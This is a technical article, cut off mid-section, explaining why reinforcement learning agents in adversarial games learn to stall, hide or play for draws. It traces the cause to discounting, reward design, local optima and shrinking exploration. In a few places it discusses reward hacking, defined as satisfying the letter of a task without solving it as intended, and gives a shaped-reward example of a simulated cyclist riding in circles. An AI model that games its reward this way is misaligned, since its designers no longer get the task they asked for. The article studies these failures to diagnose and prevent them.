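# Why reinforcement learning agents in adversarial games settle for limiting losses instead of trying to win

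## What it means to settle for not losing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward in future. In games against an opponent, this method has produced players stronger than any human, but also agents that stop trying to win. One agent in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to lift its buildings into the air, out of its opponent's reach, instead of learning to fight.

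An agent that settles for not losing may hide, stall, refuse to attack or play for a draw. This behaviour is often a failure of training, but it can also be the best response to the reward the designers specified or to an unbeatable opponent. A remedy for one of these causes may not work for another. Distinguishing them requires terms from both reinforcement learning and game theory.

### Policies, returns and rewards

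A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action. An episode is one game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward of an episode. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training tries to raise the expected value of G. It has no other standard of good play.

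Discounting alone can favour stalling. If the only reward in a game is −1 for losing and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a loss on step 100 contributes about −0.37 to the return and a loss on step 500 about −0.007, so an agent that is certain to lose still gets a higher return by losing later. *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023) uses this effect in a mathematical game where one player receives 0 until the game ends and −1 when it does, which encourages that player to delay the ending for as long as possible. Discounting also shrinks the reward for any win that takes a long time to prepare.

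In most contests the natural reward is sparse, which means the agent receives reward only for the final result. A typical scheme gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a draw score, often 0, for a game that ends without a winner or reaches a time limit. An agent that starts out moving at random loses nearly every game against a competent opponent, so sparse reward gives it plenty of information about losing and hardly any about winning. Designers often make learning easier by adding shaped reward, which the agent receives for intermediate events such as capturing a piece.

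Shaping can change what the agent learns to do. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly rather than play to win. The designer can avoid this problem by assigning a number Φ(s) to every position s and adding a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. When these added rewards are discounted and summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end of the game, the sum depends only on the starting position, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Other forms of shaping are not guaranteed to preserve it.

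### How the agent improves

The cases from StarCraft II onwards use two families of learning method. Value learning, of which Q-learning is the standard example, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each position s: the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate a little towards what the step revealed,

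Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is the step size, r the reward just received, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next position s′. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. If its first attacks all ended badly, the estimate for attacking is low, the agent rarely attacks, and the estimate gets few chances to recover.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network's parameters θ directly, in small steps that should each raise the expected return J(θ). PPO (proximal policy optimization) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) are both policy-gradient methods. Both also learn to estimate how good each position is, and use that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, while A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel.

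A reinforcement learning agent needs to explore, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. A Q-learning agent commonly explores with the epsilon-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise the action it rates highest. A policy-gradient agent samples its actions from the probabilities its network produces, and designers often add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for staying random. An exploration schedule sets how this randomness shrinks during training.

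Most of these games are zero-sum, so one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The designers may train the agent against a fixed program, against an opponent curriculum (a planned sequence of opponents, usually from easy to hard), or by self-play, in which the agent plays current or past copies of itself. Self-play does not guarantee progress. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, considers players that each keep switching to the best reply to the other's last policy. If the process settles down, the result is optimal play, but in some simple games it cycles forever between policies that are easy to beat.

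### Loss-limiting policies and local optima

A loss-limiting policy keeps losses small or delays them, and makes no real attempt to win. This definition covers only the behaviour, not its causes. The signs are few attacking actions, long episodes, many games that run out of time, and a win rate that stays near zero while the loss rate falls.

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would earn more. In symbols, θ is a local optimum if J(θ′) ≤ J(θ) for every θ′ within some small distance of θ, while some θ* further away has J(θ*) > J(θ). Training proceeds by small changes, so it can get stuck at such a policy. According to Murphy's survey, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common types of policy, whereas Q-learning with a neural network may fail to converge at all. Guaranteed convergence is an advantage,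 but the policy reached may be one of hiding in a corner.

### Four situations that look alike

In the simplest case the agent is stuck, meaning that a better policy exists under the same reward and against the same opponents, but training has not found it. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) deals with "deceptive" games, some of which give an early reward for an action that then limits further exploration. Avoiding an immediate loss can act as such a reward. A stuck agent need not play cautiously, though. In *A New Challenge* (2020), a study of the board game Tetris Link, networks that trained only against themselves soon repeated the same game, with a constant reward per episode. Larger networks did not fix this, and the researchers then trained five different agents against one another in random order.

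An agent may also be cautious because caution earns the most reward. If the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, an attack that wins four games in ten and loses six has an expected reward of −0.2, which is worse than a draw. A designer who wanted the agent to attack in that case has written the wrong reward. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) offers this kind of explanation for an agent that converged to defensive play, saying that the penalty of 1.0 for losing and the uneven risks of the available shots favoured survival. That agent is a borderline example because it still won a high share of its matches.

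Caution of this kind can overlap with reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning a solution that satisfies the letter of the task but does not solve it as desired. A stuck agent, however, is not reward hacking, because it collects less reward than it could. Nor is it self-sabotaging, as *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the term. Self-sabotaging agents act against their own incentives in the underlying game because their training objective rewards it, for instance by having them minimise a teammate's reward. In a zero-sum game, minimising the other player's reward is the same as maximising one's own, so the conflict disappears.

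Then there are games in which perfect play by both sides gives a draw. Noughts and crosses is the familiar one. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The minimax value of a game is the best average result that a player can guarantee against the most damaging possible opponent:

v = max over π of min over μ of R(π, μ).

Here π ranges over the player's own policies, μ over the opponent's, and R is the player's expected result. In noughts and crosses v is 0, because each side can force a draw and neither can force more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that max-min equals min-max in two-player zero-sum games, so each such game has a single value. Two policies that each guarantee this value form a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain by switching alone. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents one learning algorithm for several board and card games, calls equilibrium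 play "perfect defence".

The guarantee covers only the worst case. Schmid points out that an optimal policy may fail to exploit any of a weak opponent's mistakes. In noughts and crosses, the first player can open in the centre, in a corner or on an edge, and all three openings have a minimax value of 0. After a corner opening, every reply except the centre loses against correct play, which makes seven losing replies out of eight. After a centre opening, only four of the eight lose. The corner is therefore much the better choice against an opponent who replies at random, even though the two openings have the same minimax value. A policy can even respond to a blunder by playing for a draw and still count as optimal, because it has still guaranteed 0 from the starting position. Game theorists rule this out with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which a policy must play optimally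 from every position, including those that only a mistake could bring about.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) uses the same game to show how much risk a player should accept to beat a weak opponent. Let p be the probability that the opponent is a particular weak player, and 1 − p the probability that it is a perfect one. Opening in the corner beats the weak player and draws with the perfect one, so its expected result is p, which is better than a certain draw whenever p is above zero. The paper also considers an unsound move that beats the weak player but loses to the perfect one. Its expected result is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is better than a certain draw only when p is above one half. Some wins against weak opponents therefore carry no risk while others require a gamble, and a loss-limiting policy misses both kinds.

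Equilibrium play can also be risky. The program Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, a variant that hides part of the board from each player. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) examines a position where the near-equilibrium choice is a tactic that wins immediately at least half the time and otherwise leaves Obscuro three points of material down. Against a much weaker player, a quiet endgame would probably have won without that risk.

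The last possibility is that the opponent is too strong to beat. The agent can then learn from the reward only how to delay defeat or, where the margin counts, how to lose by less. A designer who trains a beginner only against an expert creates this condition, intentionally or not. An agent that learned to hide from an expert may later get stuck, still hiding when it meets an opponent it could beat.

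### Telling them apart

Finding one better policy is enough to show that an agent is stuck. That policy might come from a hand-written attacking script, a human player, or a second training run with more exploration or easier opponents. It must earn a higher return than the cautious policy against the same opponents and under the same reward, including discount and shaping. If training then resumes from the better policy and the agent does not drift back into hiding, the difficulty lay in reaching good play, and better exploration or an easier route to it may work. Failing to find a better policy is only weak evidence that the cautious one is best, since the search may have failed for the same reasons as the original training.

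Researchers can test whether the reward itself favours caution by measuring the return and win rate of policies ranging from passive to aggressive. If the policies that win more games earn less return, training worked and the reward needs rewriting. Changing the reward and watching whether the agent starts to attack is less decisive, because a new reward can also free an agent that was stuck in a passive policy even though the old reward favoured winning.

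To check whether a cautious policy is an equilibrium strategy, a tester can measure its exploitability, which is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent best suited to beat it. The tester freezes the policy and looks for that opponent, called the best response. Freezing one side turns the contest into a single-agent problem, as Schmid notes, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response when the game is too large to compute one exactly. No opponent can beat a policy that forces a draw in noughts and crosses, but the best response will beat an agent that hides in a corner if there is any way into the corner. The test is particularly useful after self-play, because two passive copies can draw every game and the training curve looks the same whether or not the draws are forced.

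Exploitability is a poor measure of general strength. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play. By this measure, it is no better than a program that always resigns. Testers should therefore also measure what Milec and colleagues call gain, which is how far a policy's expected result against a specific opponent exceeds the value of the game. A policy can be sound but passive, with zero exploitability and almost no gain against opponents who blunder.

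To find out whether the opponent is too strong, the tester freezes it and looks for a best response, which shows the most that any agent could have achieved against it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses this maximum to judge a poker agent, dividing the agent's winnings against each opponent by the most that anyone could win from that opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, agents could win the most from reckless opponents. The cautious ones, nicknamed nit and rock, left so little to win that all the agents' results clustered near zero, so a low score against them does not point to bad learning.

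An approximate ceiling can be badly wrong, however. Milec and colleagues describe a tiny game of Battleships, on a two-by-two board with one single-square ship, against an opponent who always shoots at the top-left corner last. Placing the ship in that corner wins every time. An earlier search method won only 25 per cent of its games when it looked one or two opposing moves ahead and assumed perfect play after that, the same rate as against a perfect opponent. With three moves of lookahead it won all of them, so a tester who stopped at two would have concluded that the opponent had no weakness.

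Whether an agent has settled for not losing also depends on which opponents it is tested against. An agent that draws every game of noughts and crosses is doing as well as anyone can against a perfect player. But if its training opponents blundered in half their games and wins earned more reward than draws, the same agent has settled for not losing, because a policy that exploited the blunders would have earned more.

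## How scoring can make an attack look worse than doing nothing

A model with only two choices is enough to show how ordinary scoring can teach an agent to stop attacking. In each game the agent either holds, which leads to a draw and earns the draw score d, or attacks. An attack needs k correct follow-up moves in a row, and the agent finds each one with probability q. If it finds them all, it wins and scores +1. One wrong move loses the game and scores −c. The attack succeeds with probability qᵏ, so its expected reward is

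A = qᵏ − c(1 − qᵏ) = (1 + c)qᵏ − c.

Under the usual scoring, with c = 1 and d = 0, an attack's expected score is 2qᵏ − 1. Suppose the attack needs three follow-up moves and the agent has five options each time. An untrained agent chooses at random, so q is 0.2. It completes 8 attacks in 1,000 and averages −0.984 per attack, while holding scores 0. When q is 0.95, it completes about 86 attacks in 100 and averages about +0.71. The two choices break even when q³ is one half, so q is about 0.79. Below that level, attacking scores less than holding on average. A low estimate of the attack's value is therefore correct for the agent's current skill, but it doesn't show what the attack could score after practice.

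Real games contain long chains of this kind. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how the risk of death compounds over successive bombs in the video game Pommerman. *GameSmith* (2026) generates games for language models to learn from by self-play. In three of its rule variants, random players draw nearly every game because they seldom complete the pattern that decides it.

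### Why the agent stops practising

Let p be the probability that the agent attacks. Its expected return is

J(p, q) = p[(1 + c)qᵏ − c] + (1 − p)d.

Training can raise J by changing how often the agent attacks or how well it follows up. The two gradients are

∂J/∂p = (1 + c)qᵏ − c − d,

∂J/∂q = p(1 + c)kqᵏ⁻¹.

The gradient on p is the expected reward for attacking minus the reward for holding. For the untrained agent it is −0.984, so training makes attacks rarer. The gradient on q is never negative, because better follow-up moves never reduce the expected reward, but it is proportional to p. If the untrained agent attacks in half its games, the gradient on q is 0.12, about an eighth of the magnitude of the gradient on p. If it attacks in one game in a hundred, the gradient on q is 0.0024. At p = 0 it is zero, so an agent that stops attacking never learns the follow-up moves that would have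 made attacking worthwhile.

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed a similar link between performance and learning in an agent that has to learn the right action in each of several situations. If u is the agent's success rate in one situation, the gradient for that situation contains the factor u(1 − u), so the agent learns very slowly where it hardly ever succeeds. Its learning curves had long plateaus, partly for this reason and partly because the situations shared parameters, so progress in one could set back another. The plateaus disappeared under supervised learning, where the agent receives the right answer whatever it does and the factor is only 1 − u. They also disappeared when the agent learned from uniformly random actions instead of its own choices.

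An agent that holds in every game earns the same return each time, so a method that learns by comparing returns has no differences to learn from. *GameSmith* guards against this by admitting a game only if at least 25 per cent of the episodes between two reference players produce a winner.

### The two basins

A basin is a set of starting points from which training leads to the same kind of policy. The model has two of them, and for c = 1, d = 0 and k = 3 the boundary between them has a simple formula. Suppose training moves p and q directly up their gradients at equal rates. Dividing one rate by the other gives

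p dp = (2q³ − 1)/(6q²) dq,

and integrating both sides shows that 3p² − q² − 1/q stays constant throughout training. The boundary is the path that arrives at p = 0 exactly when q reaches the break-even level:

p² = (q² + 1/q)/3 − 0.63.

An agent that starts above this curve learns the follow-up moves in time, and its attack rate recovers. An agent that starts below it stops attacking before it learns them. An initial attack rate of 35 per cent is enough when q is 0.5, but the agent needs 51 per cent when q is 0.4. At q = 0.2, the level of random play, the formula gives a p above 1, so no initial attack rate is enough. An agent that begins by attacking in half its games stops altogether when q has risen only to 0.24. If it begins by attacking in every game, q reaches 0.59 before it stops, which is short of 0.79.

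The policy at p = 0 is a local optimum. Attacking slightly more often lowers the return and a slightly better q leaves it unchanged, even though a policy that always attacked and never erred would earn 1. The formula also suggests that an agent could avoid this optimum, without any change to the scoring, by first learning the follow-up moves from demonstrations or against weak opponents. It would then start on the side of the boundary where attacking more often raises the return.

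A neural network's action probabilities normally get close to zero without reaching it. Suppose p and q each come from one parameter through a logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and training follows the exact gradients at equal rates. If p starts at 0.5 and q at 0.2, the attack rate falls to about one game in 150,000 by the time q reaches break-even, and only then recovers. Holding is therefore a plateau that training with exact gradients eventually leaves. But a real agent estimates its gradients from the games it plays, and at that attack rate it may finish training without seeing another attack.

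Sampling can also make an agent more likely to hold for a draw. Policy-gradient methods usually compare each return with a baseline, the return the agent currently expects. An agent that has lost almost all its early games has a baseline near −1, so a draw counts as a large improvement. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves a related result for an agent choosing between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. If the agent learns by natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, with a fixed baseline below zero, it has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. This can happen because each time it picks that action, it becomes more likely to pick it again. Most training programs update the baseline during training, which limits how far the theorem applies to them, but an early run of draws can still teach the agent to favour holding before the baseline catches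 up.

Agents can commit to an inferior policy very early in training. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) trained policy-gradient agents on a problem with no opponent, in which a simulated bricklayer chooses how hard to work over a 49-year career. Within the first 1 per cent of training, eight of ten runs committed to maximum effort at the start of the career. All eight ended with nearly the same inferior policy, which the other two escaped. For a simplified version of the problem, they derived a condition under which the first expected update favours the action with the better immediate reward. Their agents erred towards too much effort, not too little, but they too committed before learning what the alternative was worth.

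### Changing the draw score and the cost of losing

Attacking and holding earn the same when

qᵏ = (c + d)/(1 + c).

The right-hand side measures where the draw lies between a loss and a win, with 0 meaning as bad as a loss and 1 as good as a win. Only this ratio affects the choice. If a win scores 1, scoring draws at −0.5 and losses at −1 is equivalent to scoring draws at 0 and losses at −⅓, because both put the draw a quarter of the way from a loss to a win. In a game with three possible results and no other rewards, the draw score and the loss penalty are therefore two ways of adjusting one number, though designers sometimes treat them as separate settings.

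The table compares five scoring schemes for an attack with three follow-up moves. The last column gives the initial attack rate that an agent with random follow-up moves needs in order to end up attacking. If B is the break-even success rate, the boundary between the basins becomes p² = (q² + 2B/q)/3 − B^(2/3).

| Draw | Loss | Break-even success rate | Break-even q | Random attack minus holding | Initial attack rate needed |
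|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 50% | 0.79 | −0.984 | none is enough |
| −0.5 | −1 | 25% | 0.63 | −0.484 | 67% |
| −1 | −1 | 0% | 0 | +0.016 | any |
| 0 | −2 | 67% | 0.87 | −1.976 | none is enough |
| 0 | −0.25 | 20% | 0.58 | −0.240 | 58% |

A draw score of −0.5 halves the success rate that an attack needs, but the first gradient still favours holding because an untrained agent earns more that way. Even if the agent begins by attacking in half its games, it ends up holding. With losses at −1, the draw score has to fall below −0.984 before a random attack beats a draw. Moderate changes to the draw score help mainly by slowing the shift from attacking to holding, which gives the agent more time to improve. The drawback is that the trained agent will give up a certain draw for an attack that wins 30 per cent of the time and loses the rest.

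Scoring a draw at −1, the same as a loss, removes the local optimum of holding for a draw, but it also removes any reason to save a game. An agent choosing between a certain draw and an attack that works one time in twenty will attack, because the attack's expected score of −0.9 is better than −1. It then loses nineteen out of twenty games that it could have drawn. In noughts and crosses, a perfect defence that ends in a draw would score the same as a loss.

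Reducing the penalty for losing has a similar effect. With a penalty of only 0.25, an attack that wins one time in four has an expected reward of about +0.06, so the agent prefers it to a draw even though it usually fails. Doubling the penalty to c = 2 has the opposite effect. An attack that wins 60 per cent of the time then has an expected reward of −0.2, and a fully trained agent is right to refuse it under that reward. A designer who raises the loss penalty to make an agent play better may therefore get more passive play, both because training leads to holding from a wider range of starting policies and because caution is the best policy in more positions.

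Some of these changes also stop the game from being zero-sum. If both players receive −0.5 for a draw, their rewards add up to −1 instead of 0, and two players who took turns winning would each do better than two who drew. Von Neumann's guarantee of a single value for the game no longer applies. A designer can keep the game zero-sum by giving one side −0.5 and the other +0.5. Armageddon chess takes this further by counting a draw as a win for Black.

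*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) includes a reward that adjusts during training. It equals 2f − 1, where f is the fraction of recent training games that ended worse for that player's side. In the hold-or-attack model, once nearly every recent game is a draw, another draw earns almost −1 and a win almost +1, so the incentive to attack grows as draws become common. Early in training, the reward works against attacking, because an agent that has just lost most of its games earns almost as much for a draw as for a win. In the study, the agent trained with this reward began with completely random play because it could not yet tell outcomes apart.

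Changing the score for a draw doesn't help if the agent expects every available move to end in a draw. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which the chess program AlphaZero, playing Black, forced a draw with a pawn move. A grandmaster commented that other moves carried no risk for Black and would have given White chances to go wrong. These moves differ in value only against an opponent who makes mistakes, as the openings in noughts and crosses do. The remedy is therefore to train the agent against opponents who make mistakes.

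### Discounting and time penalties

If an agent can only lose, discounting gives it a reason to stall, whatever the draw score, but only when the length of the game can vary. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that if every episode has H steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's return by γᴴ and does not change their ranking. If success can end the episode early, discounting favours policies that succeed sooner. By the same algebra, discounting a penalty for failure favours policies that fail later.

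Discounting also lowers the value of attacks that take a long time to succeed but can fail early, even when a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Suppose a wrong move loses the game at step 10, while a successful attack wins at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the loss counts as −0.90 and the win as only +0.37. If a draw scores 0, the attack must succeed about 71 per cent of the time to match holding for a draw, compared with 50 per cent without discounting.

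Discounting can also make a penalty for draws negligible. Suppose the agent receives −1 for losing or for reaching a limit of 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a draw is only about −0.00004 when measured from the start of the game, while losing at step 100 after a failed attack carries a penalty of about −0.37. An agent choosing at the start between attacking and holding therefore has almost no incentive to avoid a draw.

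The direct remedy is to set γ to 1, which is possible whenever games are certain to end. Adalat and colleagues show that γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H), where H is the maximum number of steps in a game, is enough to keep the gap between the discounted return and the true probability of success below ξ. For a game of up to 500 steps and a gap of at most 0.05, the bound is about 0.9999. Gao and colleagues used 0.9 in their Pommerman experiments, where a death 50 steps away therefore counts as only −0.005.

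Even without discounting, sparse reward can leave an agent indifferent to how long a game lasts, because every loss scores the same. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, agents trained on rewards of −1, 0 and +1 took a long time to unlearn moves that ran out the clock against a perfect player, and at the end of training they still did not resist as well as they could in lost positions. A hand-tuned reward produced optimal play quickly, but it required knowing exactly how the evaluation would score games.

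Designers can discourage stalling by subtracting a small amount λ from the agent's score at every step. In a game with a 500-step limit and λ = 0.001, a draw on time is worth −0.5 and a defeat at step 20 is worth −1.02. If attacks finish at around step 20, the break-even success rate falls to 26 per cent, about the same as with a draw score of −0.5. But with λ = 0.01, the draw is worth −5 and the early defeat only −1.2, so an agent that cannot win does best to lose quickly. Even a win scores lower than a defeat at step 20 if it takes more than 220 steps. A defeat at step t scores lower than a draw only if the extra penalty for playing on to the limit, λ(H − t), is less than c + d, the difference between a draw and a loss before step penalties.

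The designers of DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, dealt with stalling without changing the reward. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the agent often moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one, and that it drew some games it could have won against people. The network's input includes a number r that rises from 0 to 1 as the game approaches a draw for lack of attacks. During play, though not during training, the designers replaced r with 1 − (1 − r)^α. With α = 2, for example, the network receives 0.75 when the game is halfway to the deadline. They also limited how often the agent could repeat a threat. Changing r in this way can help only if the agent has already learned to attack when time is short.

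### Shaped reward and the invariance theorem

A designer can leave the final score alone and reward or penalise events during the game, but the choice of events can itself favour passive play. Ubisoft compared several schemes in its fighting game For Honor, all but one of which were built on +10 for a win and −10 for a loss. An "aggressive" version added a reward for each hit landed, and a "defensive" one added a penalty for each hit taken. In the hold-or-attack model, a penalty for hits taken makes attacking less worthwhile. If an attack leads to three extra hits, each penalised by 0.1, the break-even success rate rises from 50 to 65 per cent. A reward for hits landed lowers the break-even rate, but it can also teach an agent to collect hits instead of winning. Rewarding hits worked better than the other schemes Ubisoft tried in the video game Atari Boxing, where it notes that being hit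 has no downside.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the shaped reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of position s, is always safe. If M is the original problem, with reward R, and M′ is the same problem with this shaped reward added, then every optimal policy in M′ is also optimal in M, and the reverse, provided that Φ is zero at the end of the game. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in position s of the original problem. These values satisfy

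Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

If we subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, we get the same equation for M′ with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). The best values in the shaped problem are therefore the old ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given position, the best action doesn't change.

Conversely, for any shaped reward that depends on single moves and lacks this form, there is some problem in which it changes the optimal policy. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A potential-based reward would have subtracted as much for riding away as it added for riding closer, so a full circle would have earned nothing overall. An event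 reward without this property may still work well in a particular game, as in Atari Boxing, but the designer has to check.

Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns a single learner, so it applies directly to a contest only when the opponent's policy is fixed. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends it to several players, each with their own potential. The shaped game then has the same Nash equilibria as the original, so a cautious policy that is an equilibrium strategy remains one after potential-based shaping.

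The guarantee covers which policies are best, but training may still fail to find them. In the hold-or-attack model, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, which leaves ∂J/∂p and ∂J/∂q unchanged. A method that follows the exact gradients therefore takes the same path as it would without shaping and stops attacking at the same point. Shaping can still help a practical policy-gradient method, which works from noisy samples and learned value estimates, by giving it earlier information about whether an action was good. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise separates the safety of shaping from its usefulness and observes that the theorems do not describe how a learner behaves in a finite amount of training.

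In Q-learning, the choice of potential can determine whether the agent explores the attack at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that in tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every position and action, adding the shaped reward has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. The agent also behaves the same way under common action-selection rules such as epsilon-greedy, which depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in the same position.

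Suppose a tabular agent with γ = 1 starts with all its estimates at zero, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its new target. If the potential is 0.5 for every position inside the attack and 0 elsewhere, the agent collects 0.5 when it first enters the attack, so its estimate for attacking rises above its estimate for holding. It keeps attacking while it works through the follow-up moves. Each of the three positions has four wrong moves, so the agent fails at most twelve times before its first win. A designer who regards exposed positions as dangerous might instead set the potential inside the attack to −0.5. The first attempt then lowers the estimate for attacking to −0.5, so the agent prefers to hold and attacks again only through a random exploratory move.

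The theorem applies to both potentials. Wiewiora points out that when the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal even once, whereas in deterministic problems optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time. In theory, adding a constant to the potential doesn't change which policy is best, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that with neural networks it can make shaping more effective, because the benefit depends on how the shaped rewards compare with the network's initial estimates and with the game's own rewards. An agent whose initial estimates are too low has to rely on random exploration to correct them, and most exploration schedules make random moves rarer as training goes on.

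## How reduced exploration closes the way out

A common schedule for epsilon-greedy exploration starts epsilon at 1, which makes every move random. It then lowers epsilon in equal steps over part of training and keeps it at a final value such as 0.1 or 0.05. Designers lower epsilon because random moves lose games that the agent has already learned to win.

In the hold-or-attack model, an agent with epsilon at 1 attacks in half its games and finds each of the three follow-up moves with probability 0.2. It therefore wins ½ × 0.2³ of its games, or one in 250. If the estimate for attacking then falls below the estimate for holding, the agent attacks only when a random choice selects it, with probability ε/2. With epsilon at 0.1, that is one game in 20. If the follow-up moves are still random, the agent wins one game in 2,500.

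Suppose epsilon falls in equal steps from 1 to 0.1 over N games, and the agent rates holding above attacking throughout. It attacks about 0.275N times, and the probability that none of these attacks wins is about e^(−0.0022N). The agent therefore finishes without a win 80 per cent of the time if the schedule lasts 100 games, and 11 per cent of the time if it lasts 1,000.

Exploration has to last until the agent has learned the follow-up moves, not just until its first win. Suppose two agents both reach an epsilon of 0.1 while rating holding best. The first has learned the follow-up moves, and random choice spoils each of them only 8 per cent of the time, so 78 per cent of its occasional attacks succeed and its estimate for attacking soon recovers. The second still plays the follow-up moves at random and loses more than 99 per cent of its attacks, so its estimate stays low. Designers can help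 an agent learn the follow-up moves sooner by action pruning, which removes moves known to be fatal, or by shaped reward that they later phase out.

*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) tested epsilon schedules directly, though not in a game. It trained a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, to set the transmission power for several users of a radio cell, and lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.05 over 90, 95, 98 or 99 per cent of training. With three users and 64 possible actions, the final rewards lay between 195 and 196 whatever the schedule (p = 0.96). With five users and 1,024 actions, the rewards ranged from 278 to 304 (p = 0.002), but runs with the same schedule varied by more than that. The slowest schedule did best and the second slowest did worst, so there was no steady trend.

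The hold-or-attack model would predict a larger effect, but the problem it describes arises when an action's value depends on skilled follow-up moves. The radio task has no such actions because its channel conditions change at random whatever the agent does. All four schedules also kept exploring for at least nine-tenths of training, so the experiment did not test stopping exploration early.

### What an entropy bonus does

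A policy-gradient agent has no epsilon, and training reduces the probability of actions that do badly. An entropy bonus counteracts this by adding βH to the training objective. H is the entropy of the action probabilities,

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient β sets how much reward the agent gives up to stay random.

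If the bonus applies to the choice between holding and attacking, the agent maximises pA + (1 − p)d + βH(p), where p is the probability of attacking, A the expected reward for attacking and d the draw score. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^((d − A)/β)).

The table shows how often the agent attacks once training has settled at this value, with draws scored as 0 and losses as −1. In the middle column, the agent chooses its follow-up moves at random, so A is −0.984. In the last column, it finds each correct move 70 per cent of the time, so A is −0.314.

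| Entropy coefficient β | Attack rate, random follow-up moves | Attack rate, follow-up moves 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically never | practically never |
| 0.05 | 1 game in 350 million | 1 game in 535 |
| 0.1 | 1 game in 19,000 | 1 game in 24 |
| 0.2 | 1 game in 138 | 1 game in 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 game in 8 | 1 game in 3 |

With an epsilon of 0.1, the agent attacks in one game in 20, however bad attacking looks. With an entropy bonus, the attack rate falls exponentially as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the agent explores least where its current skill is worst. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.01 before the agent has learned the follow-up moves therefore ends exploration of the attack almost completely. The bonus has the advantage of rarely disrupting play later on. With β at 0.2, an agent that has mastered the attack (A = 1) holds in fewer than one game in 100.

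Seven widely used reinforcement learning libraries use low entropy coefficients, between 0 and 0.01, according to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own experiments, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results. The experiments included about 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each, with seven algorithms on five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and three-by-three Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. With their coefficients tuned in this way, PPO and two similar policy-gradient methods matched or beat four algorithms designed specially for such games.

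Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability, not passivity, and better exploration is only one possible reason for the gain. When players hide information, good play is often random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a bonus for randomness pushes the policy toward such play. The bonus can also damp the cycles that self-play tends to produce. The study is good evidence that default coefficients are too low for this kind of game, but weaker evidence that raising them would get a passive agent to attack.

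### On-policy and off-policy estimates

Exploration also affects what the agent believes an attack is worth, and the effect depends on the learning method. An on-policy method estimates the return of the policy that the agent is following, random moves included. SARSA is the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

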